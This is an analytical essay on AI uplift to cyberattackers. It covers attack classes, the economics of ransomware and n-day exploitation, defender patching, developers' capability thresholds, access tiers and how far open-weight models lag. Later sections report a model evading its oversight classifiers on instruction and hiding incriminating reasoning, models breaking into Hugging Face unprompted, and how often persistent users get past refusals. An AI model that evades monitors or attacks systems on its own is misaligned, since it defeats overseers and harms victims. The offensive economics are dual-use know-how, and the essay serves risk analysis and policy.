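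The state service is the most capable, but its success rate has less room to rise. If it already succeeds in 80% of its priority operations, even a perfect model could add only 20 percentage points. It probably gains more from saving its specialists' time. If each operation took half as much of that time, the service could run more of them. Cheaper zero-days would also change which targets are worth attacking. A service that expects to lose an exploit once a victim discovers it will save an expensive one for an important target, but it could use a cheap one on a supplier or a local government.

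The simulated experts thought that 2025 models could not help much with the sophisticated exploits a state would need to attack a large power company. They expected a model that solved the hardest benchmark tasks to help considerably, and the zero-days that the Astra models have found suggest that current models are closer to this second case. A state can also afford to run open-weight models on its own machines, which would avoid the monitoring that exposed GTG-1002.

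### Whether the crew gains most

A crew could gain a lot from a model because its members can already do most of what the model can't, but lack time. They can recognise a false result, buy access to a network, run the servers and collect the money. They also leave thousands of companies alone only because attacking them would take too long. Irregular expects models to ease shortages of specialist skills too, so attackers may soon no longer stall while they look for someone who can, say, find the flaw in an unusual digital signature scheme.

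There are good objections. Murray and colleagues' models don't show larger gains for OC3 than for other tiers, and their human experts expected AI to help weaker crews more than stronger ones. RAND's trial, though inconclusive, also suggests that novices gain more. But weaker crews may make fewer attacks, so raising their skill might add less to the total than the average gain suggests.

Crews may also not want to attack five times as many companies, since more attacks mean more chances of detection, more evidence for investigators and more negotiations to handle at once. Partly for these reasons, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver of the change in risk in Murray and colleagues' models. There was also no clear sign that ransomware crews would move on to large companies. If the crew makes no extra attempts, the central estimate falls from 5.3 to 2.4 times.

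States' gains from AI may matter more, even if they are smaller by this measure. The Frontier Model Forum says that highly skilled, well-resourced attackers may get less immediate value from AI tools but could cause the greatest harm. For example, one additional successful attack on a telephone network could do more damage than fifty on freight companies.

The crew therefore probably gains the most additional successful attacks per operator, while novices see the largest proportional increase. The state may gain the most in the value of what it steals or damages, but the evidence for this is the weakest, because there are no trials and the most capable teams seldom leave records that investigators can study.

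### What human direction adds

Nobody appears to have measured how much an expert's guidance improves a frontier model's attacks. AISI says it could have improved the results on Zero Energy, and in NeuroGrid the best human-only team still beat the best AI team. But many students in Tang and colleagues' contest did worse than the same models running alone, so the benefit depends on who guides the model. Three contributions seem likely to matter most, and invented examples illustrate how large they might be.

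An operator can choose better targets. Suppose a model's attacks succeed 60% of the time against half of the companies on a list and never against the other half. If it attacks companies at random, it succeeds 30% of the time. An operator who can tell the two groups apart can double that rate without using the model more. Knowing the business also helps. Someone who has worked in logistics would know that a freight company is under more pressure in the week before Christmas than in February, and that its warehouse system matters more than its website.

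People can also remove false findings before the model acts on them. Suppose a model reports 20 flaws in a live system, of which only five are real, and each attempt on a false one has a 5% chance of alerting the owner. The model would have about a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) of trying all 15 false ones without alerting the owner. If an expert rules out 12 of them first, the chance rises to 86%. This human review should become less useful as models get better at testing their own findings in a copy of the target, though they can't copy a system they know little about.

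The third contribution is judging when to stop. Suppose a spy already has access to a company's email, and breaking into one more server would add 5% to the value of the operation but carry a 10% chance of losing everything. The expected value is 0.9 × 1.05, or 94.5% of what the spy has now, so the spy should leave the server alone. A model told to collect as much as possible might continue, much as the AI attackers Antani described took decoys they had recognised as possible traps.

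Each of these contributions takes time, so steering reduces the number of attacks an operator can run. A ransomware crew might check only the riskiest actions, because losing one victim among many matters little to it. A spy targeting one particular ministry would want to approve far more of them. Operators who could afford either approach may therefore supervise the same model very differently.

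A trial could measure this by comparing how the same model performs on its own, when directed by novices and when directed by experts. Adding a group of experts without AI would also show how much the model helps them. The test network would need an active defender, because much of the benefit of good judgment is in avoiding detection.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time in the crew's central case.

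| Change | Successful attacks compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| None (central case) | 5.3 times |
| The model takes over 80% of working time instead of 60% | 8.7 times |
| The model takes over 30% of working time | 3.3 times |
| The model does its share 100 times as fast as a person, not 10 | 6.0 times |
| The model improves only first access | 2.9 times |
| Defenders stop half of the attacks that would have succeeded | 2.6 times |

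The share of work that a model can take over matters much more than how fast it does that work. That share is poorly known because published accounts of real attacks rarely report how long people spent on each task. Time sheets from authorised penetration tests would be a useful substitute, although these tests don't involve negotiation or money laundering.

The success rates may be too optimistic even if the model performs as well as assumed. A crew that could previously enter only the worst-defended companies would now get into some better-defended ones, where it is more likely to fail at the later steps. Halving the failures at the first three steps would then multiply the overall success rate by less than 2.4. An active defender could reduce the success rate further, and the evidence on how well the newest models avoid active defenders is still weak.

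The baseline matters as much as any of these. If free tools such as ARTEX and a cheap open-weight model already let the crew carry out three times as many successful attacks as it could without AI, a frontier model that raised the total to 5.3 times would add only a factor of about 1.8. Effective safeguards on the frontier model would remove that added factor, but the crew would keep its threefold gain. As open-weight models improve, more of the crew's total gain will come from tools that no developer can withdraw.

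## Attacks that are dangerous without full autonomy

The 2017 NotPetya attack was probably the costliest cyberattack on record, and it happened before any language model could write a working exploit. Hackers from Russian military intelligence broke into a small Ukrainian accounting software company and used its update system to send out NotPetya, a program that destroyed data while posing as ransomware. It spread through victims' networks using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched more than three months earlier. The White House put the total damage at over $10 billion, and the shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million.

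In the same year, intruders also used an n-day to steal data on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, which agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle the case. Exploiting the flaw and getting the data out took the attackers months (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*).

In both cases people chose the target, prepared the tools and decided when to strike. NotPetya spread by itself once released, but that required only ordinary code. Skilled labour was the scarce resource. Zhuo and colleagues, like Irregular, argue that defenders have long relied on this scarcity. Attackers could hit thousands of targets only with crude automated tools, whereas an AI agent can adapt to each one.

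A model can be dangerous well before it can run a whole attack alone. The International AI Safety Report, published in early 2026, said nobody had reported an AI carrying out an attack autonomously from start to finish. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told TechInformed that this "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers already use AI to find flaws and build exploits.

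The argument applies most to groups that have the intent and money to attack but too few skilled people, and less to the attackers behind NotPetya, who had the specialists they needed.

### Five classes of attack

The table lists five classes of attack, starting with the one where the evidence of danger from AI is strongest.

| Class | What has been scarce | What AI can take over | What people still do |
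|---|---|---|---|
| Mass use of n-days | Specialists who can turn a patch into an exploit within days | Comparing software versions, writing and launching exploits | Set up the system, make use of the access |
| Theft of valuable secrets | Skilled staff for long operations, analysts to read the results | Running several intrusions at once, sorting stolen data | Choose targets, stay hidden, judge what matters |
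| Extortion of many weakly defended organisations | Skilled hours per victim | Moving through networks, reading stolen files, drafting demands | Negotiate, launder the money |
| Compromise of widely used software | A way into a trusted supplier, or a flaw in common code | Searching code, sorting stolen logins | Choose the supplier, disguise the change, pick victims to pursue |
| Attacks on industrial control and critical infrastructure | Knowledge of one particular plant | Getting through the office network, reading manuals, finding flaws in old devices | Work out how to cause a physical effect |

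A ranking by the damage that one successful attack could do would look very different, with the last two classes probably at the top.

### Mass use of n-days

This class comes first because investigators have seen AI do the scarce part of the work in a real operation, using the exploit_agent system that Google found. The task also suits a model because it requires much less reading than hunting for zero-days, as Hindustan Times explains.

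The August attacks on printer-management software show how little time defenders have to respond. The attacker hit hundreds of organisations four days after disclosure, which was not especially fast. OKDiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026) reports that researchers had used AI to make working exploits within a day.

The best evidence for scepticism comes from VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). The comparable figures were 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Meanwhile, the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months. If AI were turning every patch into an attack, the number of flaws exploited early should have risen too.

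Garrity also found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation had fallen from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. The surge in publications may explain part of this fall. When more of the known flaws are new, the ones attackers exploit will tend to be newer too, even if attackers don't get to any given flaw sooner.

Garrity's data are less reassuring than they first appear because they end in June, before ARTEX was available and before the zero-day count jumped in August. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which came out three months later, concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Garrity also counts flaws rather than victims, so a flaw used against ten companies adds as much to Garrity's total as one used against a thousand.

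The damage is limited because each exploit works on only one product, and only until its users update. The attacker also needs staff to make use of each break-in, although they might sell some of the access to brokers. Because current tools are noisy, a company that watches its network has a fair chance of noticing the attack.

### Theft of valuable secrets

The evidence that attackers use AI to steal data is about as good as the evidence on n-days. But we lack evidence that AI has let them steal secrets they couldn't have stolen before.

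In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the best-documented case, AI seems mainly to have made up for a shortage of staff.

More recently, Google saw attackers use CAIRN, another open-source framework, against the American aerospace industry, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* (2026). Help Net Security reports that a group linked to China was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage. According to OKDiario, Microsoft has described AI agents that search public code for forgotten login keys and use them to steal data from its Azure cloud only five minutes after a key is left there.

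Microsoft also linked a framework called CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet provider, where the intruder accessed subscriber records. The intruder planted hidden back doors on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). A spy can use such records to find out who uses which connection, but they are also worth money to criminals.

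The risk of making detectable noise limits this class of attack more than any other. A spy usually needs to stay inside a network for weeks, and the most valuable secrets tend to be on networks that are monitored or have no internet connection. An operator can slow the agent down and approve each step, but this loses much of the labour saving. If a theft succeeds, however, the victim can do little about it, because a company can restore encrypted files from a backup but can't take back a design that a rival has already seen.

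### Extortion of many weakly defended organisations

An extortion attempt is worth making only if the expected payment exceeds the cost:

smallest worthwhile ransom = cost per attempt / (chance of success × chance of payment)

Murray and colleagues modelled a ransomware crew that spends $5,000 on each attempt. The technical attack works 6.4% of the time and 30% of victims pay, so the crew needs a ransom of about $260,000 to break even. If an AI model cut the cost of an attempt to $1,000, the break-even ransom would fall to about $52,000. If the AI model also doubled the attack's chance of success, it would fall to about $26,000, which many medical practices, schools and small councils that could never pay $260,000 could pay.

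AI may also increase how much each victim pays. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that ransomware became the standard way to make money because studying each victim cost too much. A model can read thousands of stolen documents and pick out the ones the victim would least want published.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The model analysed the victims' finances to help set the demands. A person still chose to run the scheme and would have had to collect the money.

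The evidence from late 2026 is more about break-ins at weakly defended organisations than about extortion. Kaspersky, a security company, found attackers using CyberStrikeAI against schools and other educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. According to OKDiario, they needed two minutes to establish themselves and three to four days to take over the network. Even at poorly defended institutions, the attackers spent most of their time on the steps after the break-in, so a school that checked its logs once a day would have had a few chances to stop them.

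This class of attack ranks third because the economic argument is strong, but nobody has published a count showing that more small organisations are being extorted. Most of the limits are familiar and non-technical, such as victims who can't or won't pay.

### Compromise of widely used software

NotPetya shows why this class of attack is so dangerous. One break-in at a supplier gave the attackers a route into its customers, who had good reason to trust its updates. A flaw in a component that many products share can have a similar effect.

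Models can find such flaws. Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, and built an exploit that would have let an attacker set up a perfect copy of a bank's website. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the library's makers have since patched the flaw. Criminals have also come close, with an AI-developed zero-day that Google intercepted in May. It got around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*.

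In the clearest case of tampering with software packages, a group tracked by Google broke into developers' accounts and packages, then used project files to target the AI assistants inside developers' tools. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes this as a new route into the software supply chain. AI was part of the target, and the case provides little evidence of how much AI helped the attackers. The same article mentions an agent-assisted system that managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, such as passwords and keys. Sorting that many secrets is tedious for a person, and a few of the keys might belong to a software supplier.

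I rank this class fourth. The models have shown the necessary skill, but AI did the decisive work in few known cases. A malicious change also has to stay in place until customers install it, and once someone spots it, the supplier can withdraw it for everyone. A thief or extortionist who gets into 5,000 companies at once then has to choose which ones to pursue, but an attacker who only wants to cause destruction doesn't, because no follow-up is needed.

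### Industrial control and critical infrastructure

Switzerland has confirmed its first five cyberattacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, and two of the five were on critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Breaking into an operator's network doesn't necessarily give an attacker control of its machinery. An intruder in a power company's accounts department, for example, may be no closer to controlling the turbines.

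Some evidence suggests that models can also help with attacks on industrial machinery. Mythos Preview has completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial attack. Claude models have found a serious flaw in open62541, a free library that industrial equipment uses to exchange data. Zhuo and colleagues worry that attackers could get in unnoticed through the many barely maintained devices in infrastructure.

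Still, there appears to be no public case in which AI helped an attacker cause physical damage, so the evidence for this class is the weakest of the five. Physical damage is hard to cause because each plant is different, operators can often switch to manual control, and mechanical safety devices work independently of the computers. Attackers would also struggle to rehearse, since few have access to a plant they could practice on.

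### Objections to the argument

Many security professionals think the concern about frontier models distracts from how attacks happen. Most attackers don't need a better exploit, because known flaws and weak passwords already get them in. The security company Rapid7 says many of the incidents it investigates begin with a known weakness that the victim hadn't dealt with, and that attackers in such cases need opportunity rather than sophistication. Garrity adds that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI assistance, or 1.3%, almost the same as the 1.4% for all flaws.

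This is a good reason to doubt that AI-discovered zero-days will soon dominate. But if there are already plenty of easy ways into systems, the number of attacks is limited by the time it takes to exploit them, and agents reduce that time. The 1.3% figure also covers only flaws that somebody reported. Attackers who find a flaw with AI have no reason to tell anyone how they found it, so the figure largely leaves out the flaws that matter most for this question.

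Another objection is that few attackers want to do as much damage as they can. Criminals need victims who stay in business long enough to pay, and most states don't want to provoke retaliation. This may well be the main reason capable models have not yet led to a disaster.

Attackers' restraint offers limited protection, because damage can go far beyond what they intended. NotPetya's main target was Ukraine, but it also hit companies around the world, including Russia's own state oil company, Rosneft. An agent that launches exploits without anyone's approval gives its operator fewer chances to notice that an attack may spread too far. Restraint also protects the public only while the few attackers who lack it are mostly unable to cause a catastrophe. If 200 groups would like to cause one and 1% of them are able to, there are two dangerous groups. If AI raises that share to 10% without changing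 anyone's motives, there are 20.

The sceptics have a stronger case on physical effects. Overheating a furnace or poisoning a water supply takes engineering knowledge that a model can't get from the network alone, and a funded operator would have to hire someone who has it. But an attacker can stop an essential service without that knowledge. NotPetya halted Maersk's port terminals by infecting ordinary Windows computers, not cranes, because nobody could tell which container belonged on which truck. Losing office computers may also seriously disrupt a hospital or a local council.

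The objection that tests lack defenders is also correct. It matters a great deal for spies and for anyone who attacks a large bank, but much less for the victims in the first and third classes, many of whom have no active defender. The four successes in Switzerland are some evidence that agents can beat the defences of real organisations, but we can't infer a success rate from them because failed attacks rarely become public.

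### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In August 2025, the US military's research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, which tested how well AI systems could find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted. According to TechInformed, the competing systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). Outside a contest, a working patch protects all users only after the software's maintainer accepts it and every user installs it.

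Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview from April 2026. In the first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using Claude Opus 4.6. A partner bank also used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after somebody had taken over a customer's email account.

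Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The public dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some without review | 5,087 |
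| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and the gap between finding and fixing has been widening. Around the start of September, the totals were 26,153 candidate flaws and 421 patches, so the models had since found about 57 new candidates for each additional patch. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down, because they took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw.

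Schneier criticized these figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, finding it odd that so few flaws had been patched and objecting that Anthropic was withholding the details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's own ledger showed only 202 fixes at the time, not the 421 on the dashboard. He also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that way. The number of serious flaws is therefore probably well below the headline figure.

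However, Garrity's most quoted number, that only 0.8% of the findings have been fixed, understates how well the system copes, because it divides the fixes by all the candidates, most of which nobody had yet checked or reported. Maintainers have fixed 12% of the reported flaws, which is a fairer measure but still a poor result.

More worryingly, Garrity found that maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, presumably because other people had found them independently. If defenders keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar models can probably find them too, and thousands of reported flaws are still unpatched.

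### The gap between a patch and its installation

A published patch protects only the people who install it, and it reveals the flaw to everyone else. When defenders use AI to fix thousands of flaws, they also create thousands of n-days, which are publicly known flaws that attackers can still exploit on unpatched systems. This is still better than leaving the flaws unfixed, but organisations that update quickly benefit first, while slow ones are exposed to more n-days than before.

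How much this matters depends on how soon an exploit arrives compared with how quickly users update. If half of the remaining unpatched machines get the patch in every period of m days, the share still open after t days is

share still open = 2^(−t/m)

Attackers most often got in by exploiting flaws, which accounted for 31% of breaches in Verizon's annual study. The median time to patch was 32 days and later got longer, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026). Garrity notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends installing the most urgent patches within as little as three days. The table applies the formula to median patch times of 32 days, two weeks and three days.

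| The exploit arrives | Median of 32 days | Median of 14 days | Median of 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day after the patch | 98% still open | 95% | 79% |
| 4 days after | 92% | 82% | 40% |
| 30 days after | 52% | 23% | 0.1% |

When exploits took a month to arrive, an organisation could do quite well by patching every two weeks. If an exploit arrives in four days, the same schedule leaves 82% of machines vulnerable. Patching in three days still helps a lot, but no organisation patches fast enough to stop an exploit that arrives the next day. Defenders then have to depend on other measures, such as requiring a second login check or keeping the vulnerable system off the internet. Real patching is also less complete than the formula assumes, since some machines never get the update.

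### When attackers have the advantage

In 2025, Guo and colleagues expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because defenders had hardly begun to use it for repairs. They thought a coordinated effort could later reverse this. Defenders have since started to use AI for repairs. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for a volunteer. Garrity thinks giving defenders access to frontier models already favours them, and calls the effect on attacks so far "real but modest". Epoch AI, by contrast, expects that if such models were widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

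These views conflict less if the balance between attackers and defenders differs between organisations. Defenders do best where one party writes the software, runs it and can update it in a day. A large cloud provider can find a flaw and fix it for all its customers the same day, before anyone outside knows about it. Firefox users are nearly as well off, because the browser normally updates itself.

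Attackers do best where these jobs are split up. A water utility may depend on a device whose maker has gone out of business and which is run by a contractor who visits twice a month. The utility can't fix a flaw in the device on its own, may never receive a patch, and might have to interrupt the water supply to install one. Meserole (2026) told the US Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that small and poorly funded operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government are especially exposed. His reasoning is the same as Irregular's about small companies. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers of these models, so he has little reason to exaggerate the danger the models pose, though he has some reason to promote their use in defence.

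Early access does little for such organisations directly. Few of them could spare someone to run a frontier model, and a council with one IT technician can't act on a list of 400 flaws. They benefit mainly when their suppliers fix flaws for them, especially when the updates install automatically.

Marlow Freight was in a similar position. It left its website unpatched for five weeks. If attackers had needed 30 days to build an exploit, the site would have been open to them for five days. With an exploit ready after four days, it was open for 31.

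## Capability thresholds and limits on access

The large AI developers publish policies that name the abilities they consider dangerous and the precautions each one requires. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which those precautions start to apply. Some thresholds for hacking depend on what a model can do alone and others on how much it helps a person, and a model can cross one kind long before the other.

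### How developers define dangerous capability

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI restated when it announced Astra's rating:

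- It can build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems "without human intervention".
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead bases its threshold on how much a model helps an attacker. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the cyber uplift level if its help with high-impact attacks would add severe expected harm. A version from earlier that year set a more specific threshold, a tenfold cut in the cost of such an attack.

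The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for hacking. They listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate and suggested tiered access as one possible response. Anthropic has since relied mainly on access limits and refusals. It gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and Claude Fable 5 refused every capture-the-flag hacking challenge in Kassianik and colleagues' tests.

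| Policy | What the model has to do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger operations by automating attacks or exploits | Mainly autonomy, though the concern is what attackers gain |
| OpenAI, Critical | Build exploits for, or attack, hardened targets alone | Autonomy |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level | Help attackers enough to add severe harm | Help to a person |
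| Anthropic, 2025 | Enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Both, with no fixed line |

OpenAI's capability thresholds for biology depend partly on how much a model helps a person. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. It is Critical if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. The Critical level for cybersecurity has no condition about helping experts.

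One reason to prefer an autonomy threshold is that it is easier to test. A developer can start a model on a target and see whether it gets in without help. To show that a model cuts the cost of an attack tenfold, the developer would need to know what attackers pay now, and few published figures exist. DeepMind's threshold is more closely tied to the harm, but deciding whether a model has crossed it takes more judgement.

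### Attacks that an autonomy threshold can miss

A threshold that requires autonomy may be reached too late to guard against attacks that people direct. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and placed none at Critical until September. In August it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained for security work, and rated it High, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. OpenAI's researchers used it to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could have combined to escape the browser's sandbox. They also found more than 400 flaws in an operating system's kernel that could give an intruder extra privileges. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, an OpenAI partner, said the model had finished in under a day research tasks that earlier models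 had failed to complete in weeks.

So a model below the Critical level was already doing part of what the first Critical condition describes when skilled people directed it. Another High model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face in July, as Shivam reports in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*. Nobody was directing it, and OpenAI was testing both models with reduced refusals at the time.

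One counterargument is that the High level exists for such cases: it requires safeguards before release, and OpenAI had them in place. With its standard safeguards on, Sol completed only 1.5% of a set of sensitive requests about building exploit chains, bypassing logins and gaining privileges. An ordinary customer in August would have got very little of the help that OpenAI's own researchers had.

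The reply works fairly well for OpenAI's products since February 2026, but two problems remain. GTG-1002 ran its espionage campaign in September 2025, five months before OpenAI treated any of its models as High. The group used Claude, so OpenAI's levels did not apply, but the case suggests that even the lower level can come after the first serious misuse. (The group breached only a handful of targets, mostly with ordinary tools, so this may not be the scale of harm that High is meant to catch.)

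The other problem is that the High rating covers a very wide range of capability. OpenAI's first High model and GPT-5.6-Cyber had the same rating, although the later model appears to have helped experts far more. A condition about helping experts, like the one for biology, would capture that difference.

Autonomy is still the right measure for the danger that a model will take harmful actions nobody asked for. OpenAI says its safeguards have to cover this danger as well as malicious users. How much a model helps a person is irrelevant to this danger, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

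### Reporting uplift as well as capability

RAND recommends that developers report how much their models help attackers. Meserole, who speaks for the developers' industry body, told Congress that evaluations should include uplift studies suited to the relevant attackers.

The cybersecurity chapter of OpenAI's system card for Astra covers benchmarks, attacks the model carried out alone on real software, and tests by Irregular. It includes no comparison of people working with and without the model, whereas the biology chapter refers to earlier uplift studies in laboratories.

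Developers can fairly object that RAND's trial took months, while a new model can arrive in weeks. They could start with a smaller study. OpenAI's researchers already use its models to look for flaws in real software. If they logged how long each task took and did a random half of the tasks without the newest model, OpenAI would have a rough estimate of uplift for experts, the group with the least evidence available. OpenAI would also have to report what tools the researchers used in each half.

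### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it began releasing the model.

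In the most important tests, Astra attacked a hardened browser and an operating system. OpenAI called these tests expert-led, but according to its system card, the experts could only supervise the model for safety and check its results. OpenAI barred them from offering ideas or influencing the direction of the research, so the results measure Astra's autonomous capability.

Astra had the targets' source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of the task. It took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a build of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

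Whether this amounts to "many" hardened systems is debatable. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and OpenAI has not named the products that Astra broke. The rating looks like a cautious reading of the evidence. That seems reasonable, because rating a model too high gives some customers unnecessary refusals for a few months, whereas OpenAI can't undo what attackers have already done with a model it rated too low.

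OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes evaluations for the Critical level. The newer model is unlikely to fall below the threshold, since it broke into AISI's Zero Energy network faster and more cheaply than its predecessor.

### What different customers can do

A company can still release a model that has a Critical rating. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra is available to subscribers on OpenAI's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI mostly limits what the model will do, rather than who can subscribe. The public version of GPT-6 Astra will review code for security flaws but will not write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw can be used in an attack, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*.

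In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests and Sol refused 59%. The gap probably exaggerates the improvement. According to its system card, OpenAI built such prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. The tests also exclude the filters that OpenAI runs around the model. For accounts that it considers risky, OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests and looks for signs of misuse across more of the user's activity.

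People who do security work can apply to a programme called Daybreak, which has two tiers. Its effect is easiest to see in OpenAI's figures for the GPT-5.6 generation, which Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports:

| Access | Intended for | Model | Sensitive requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Any customer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
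| Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | Approved security researchers and testers | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

Blue members get help with finding flaws, analysing malware and responding to break-ins, but on the most sensitive requests they get little more help than the public. Nearly all the extra help with those requests goes to Red members. Applicants have to verify their identity and make legal declarations about how they will use the model. Since September, individual Daybreak accounts have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that makes an account much harder to steal. This matters because a state service that could not pass the vetting might try to take over an approved user's account.

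OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced security work, and Blue members were to follow. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that is trained to stay within the scope a researcher sets and that checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

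OpenAI checks Astra for unauthorised actions by the model as well as for misuse by customers. Automated classifiers monitor its reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In ChatGPT or Codex (OpenAI's coding tool), the user may then have to review the action before the model continues, while a task run through the developer interface ends.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra sometimes evaded this monitoring when testers told it to. The model also controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI has seen such evasion mainly when the model was told to do it, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

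### How safeguards change uplift

Safeguards probably reduce uplift most for novices, who seem to run into more refusals, as in Tang and colleagues' contest. Each refusal also hinders a novice more. If a model will find a flaw but won't build the exploit, a novice can't build it by hand as an expert could.

A refusal rate says little about how safeguards hold up against somebody who persists, which is where monitoring of accounts comes in. Suppose each disallowed request has an independent 8.5% chance of getting an answer, which is Astra's failure rate in OpenAI's tests. A user whom nobody is watching would get an answer eventually. If the developer closes the account after one refusal in five, the formula for detected break-ins gives a 32% chance of ever getting one:

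0.085 / (1 − 0.915 × 0.8) = 0.32

If the developer closes the account after half of the refusals, the chance of getting an answer falls to 16%. A successful attack may also need dozens of answers. But closing accounts this readily will also shut out many students and legitimate testers, whose requests can look identical to an attacker's.

The effect of access limits on a funded operator depends on what else it can use. The crew attacking Marlow Freight can exploit a known flaw with its own staff, a bought login or an open-weight model, so a refusal causes it some delay and expense. But few people can find an unknown flaw in a hardened browser, and a finished exploit is expensive, so safeguards on the best models could deny even a rich operator most of the uplift until an open-weight model can do the same work.

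### How far behind open-weight models are

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can remove the model's refusals. AISI therefore measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. It gave open and closed models the same 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. For each open model, it found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their release dates. It made a similar comparison on its cyber ranges.

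| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Single tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Single tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the lag of open models behind closed ones at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag in the last row falls outside that range, even though Sonnet 4.5 was not the best closed model of its time. The lag looks longer for whole attacks than for single skills, though the evidence from cyber ranges is weaker.

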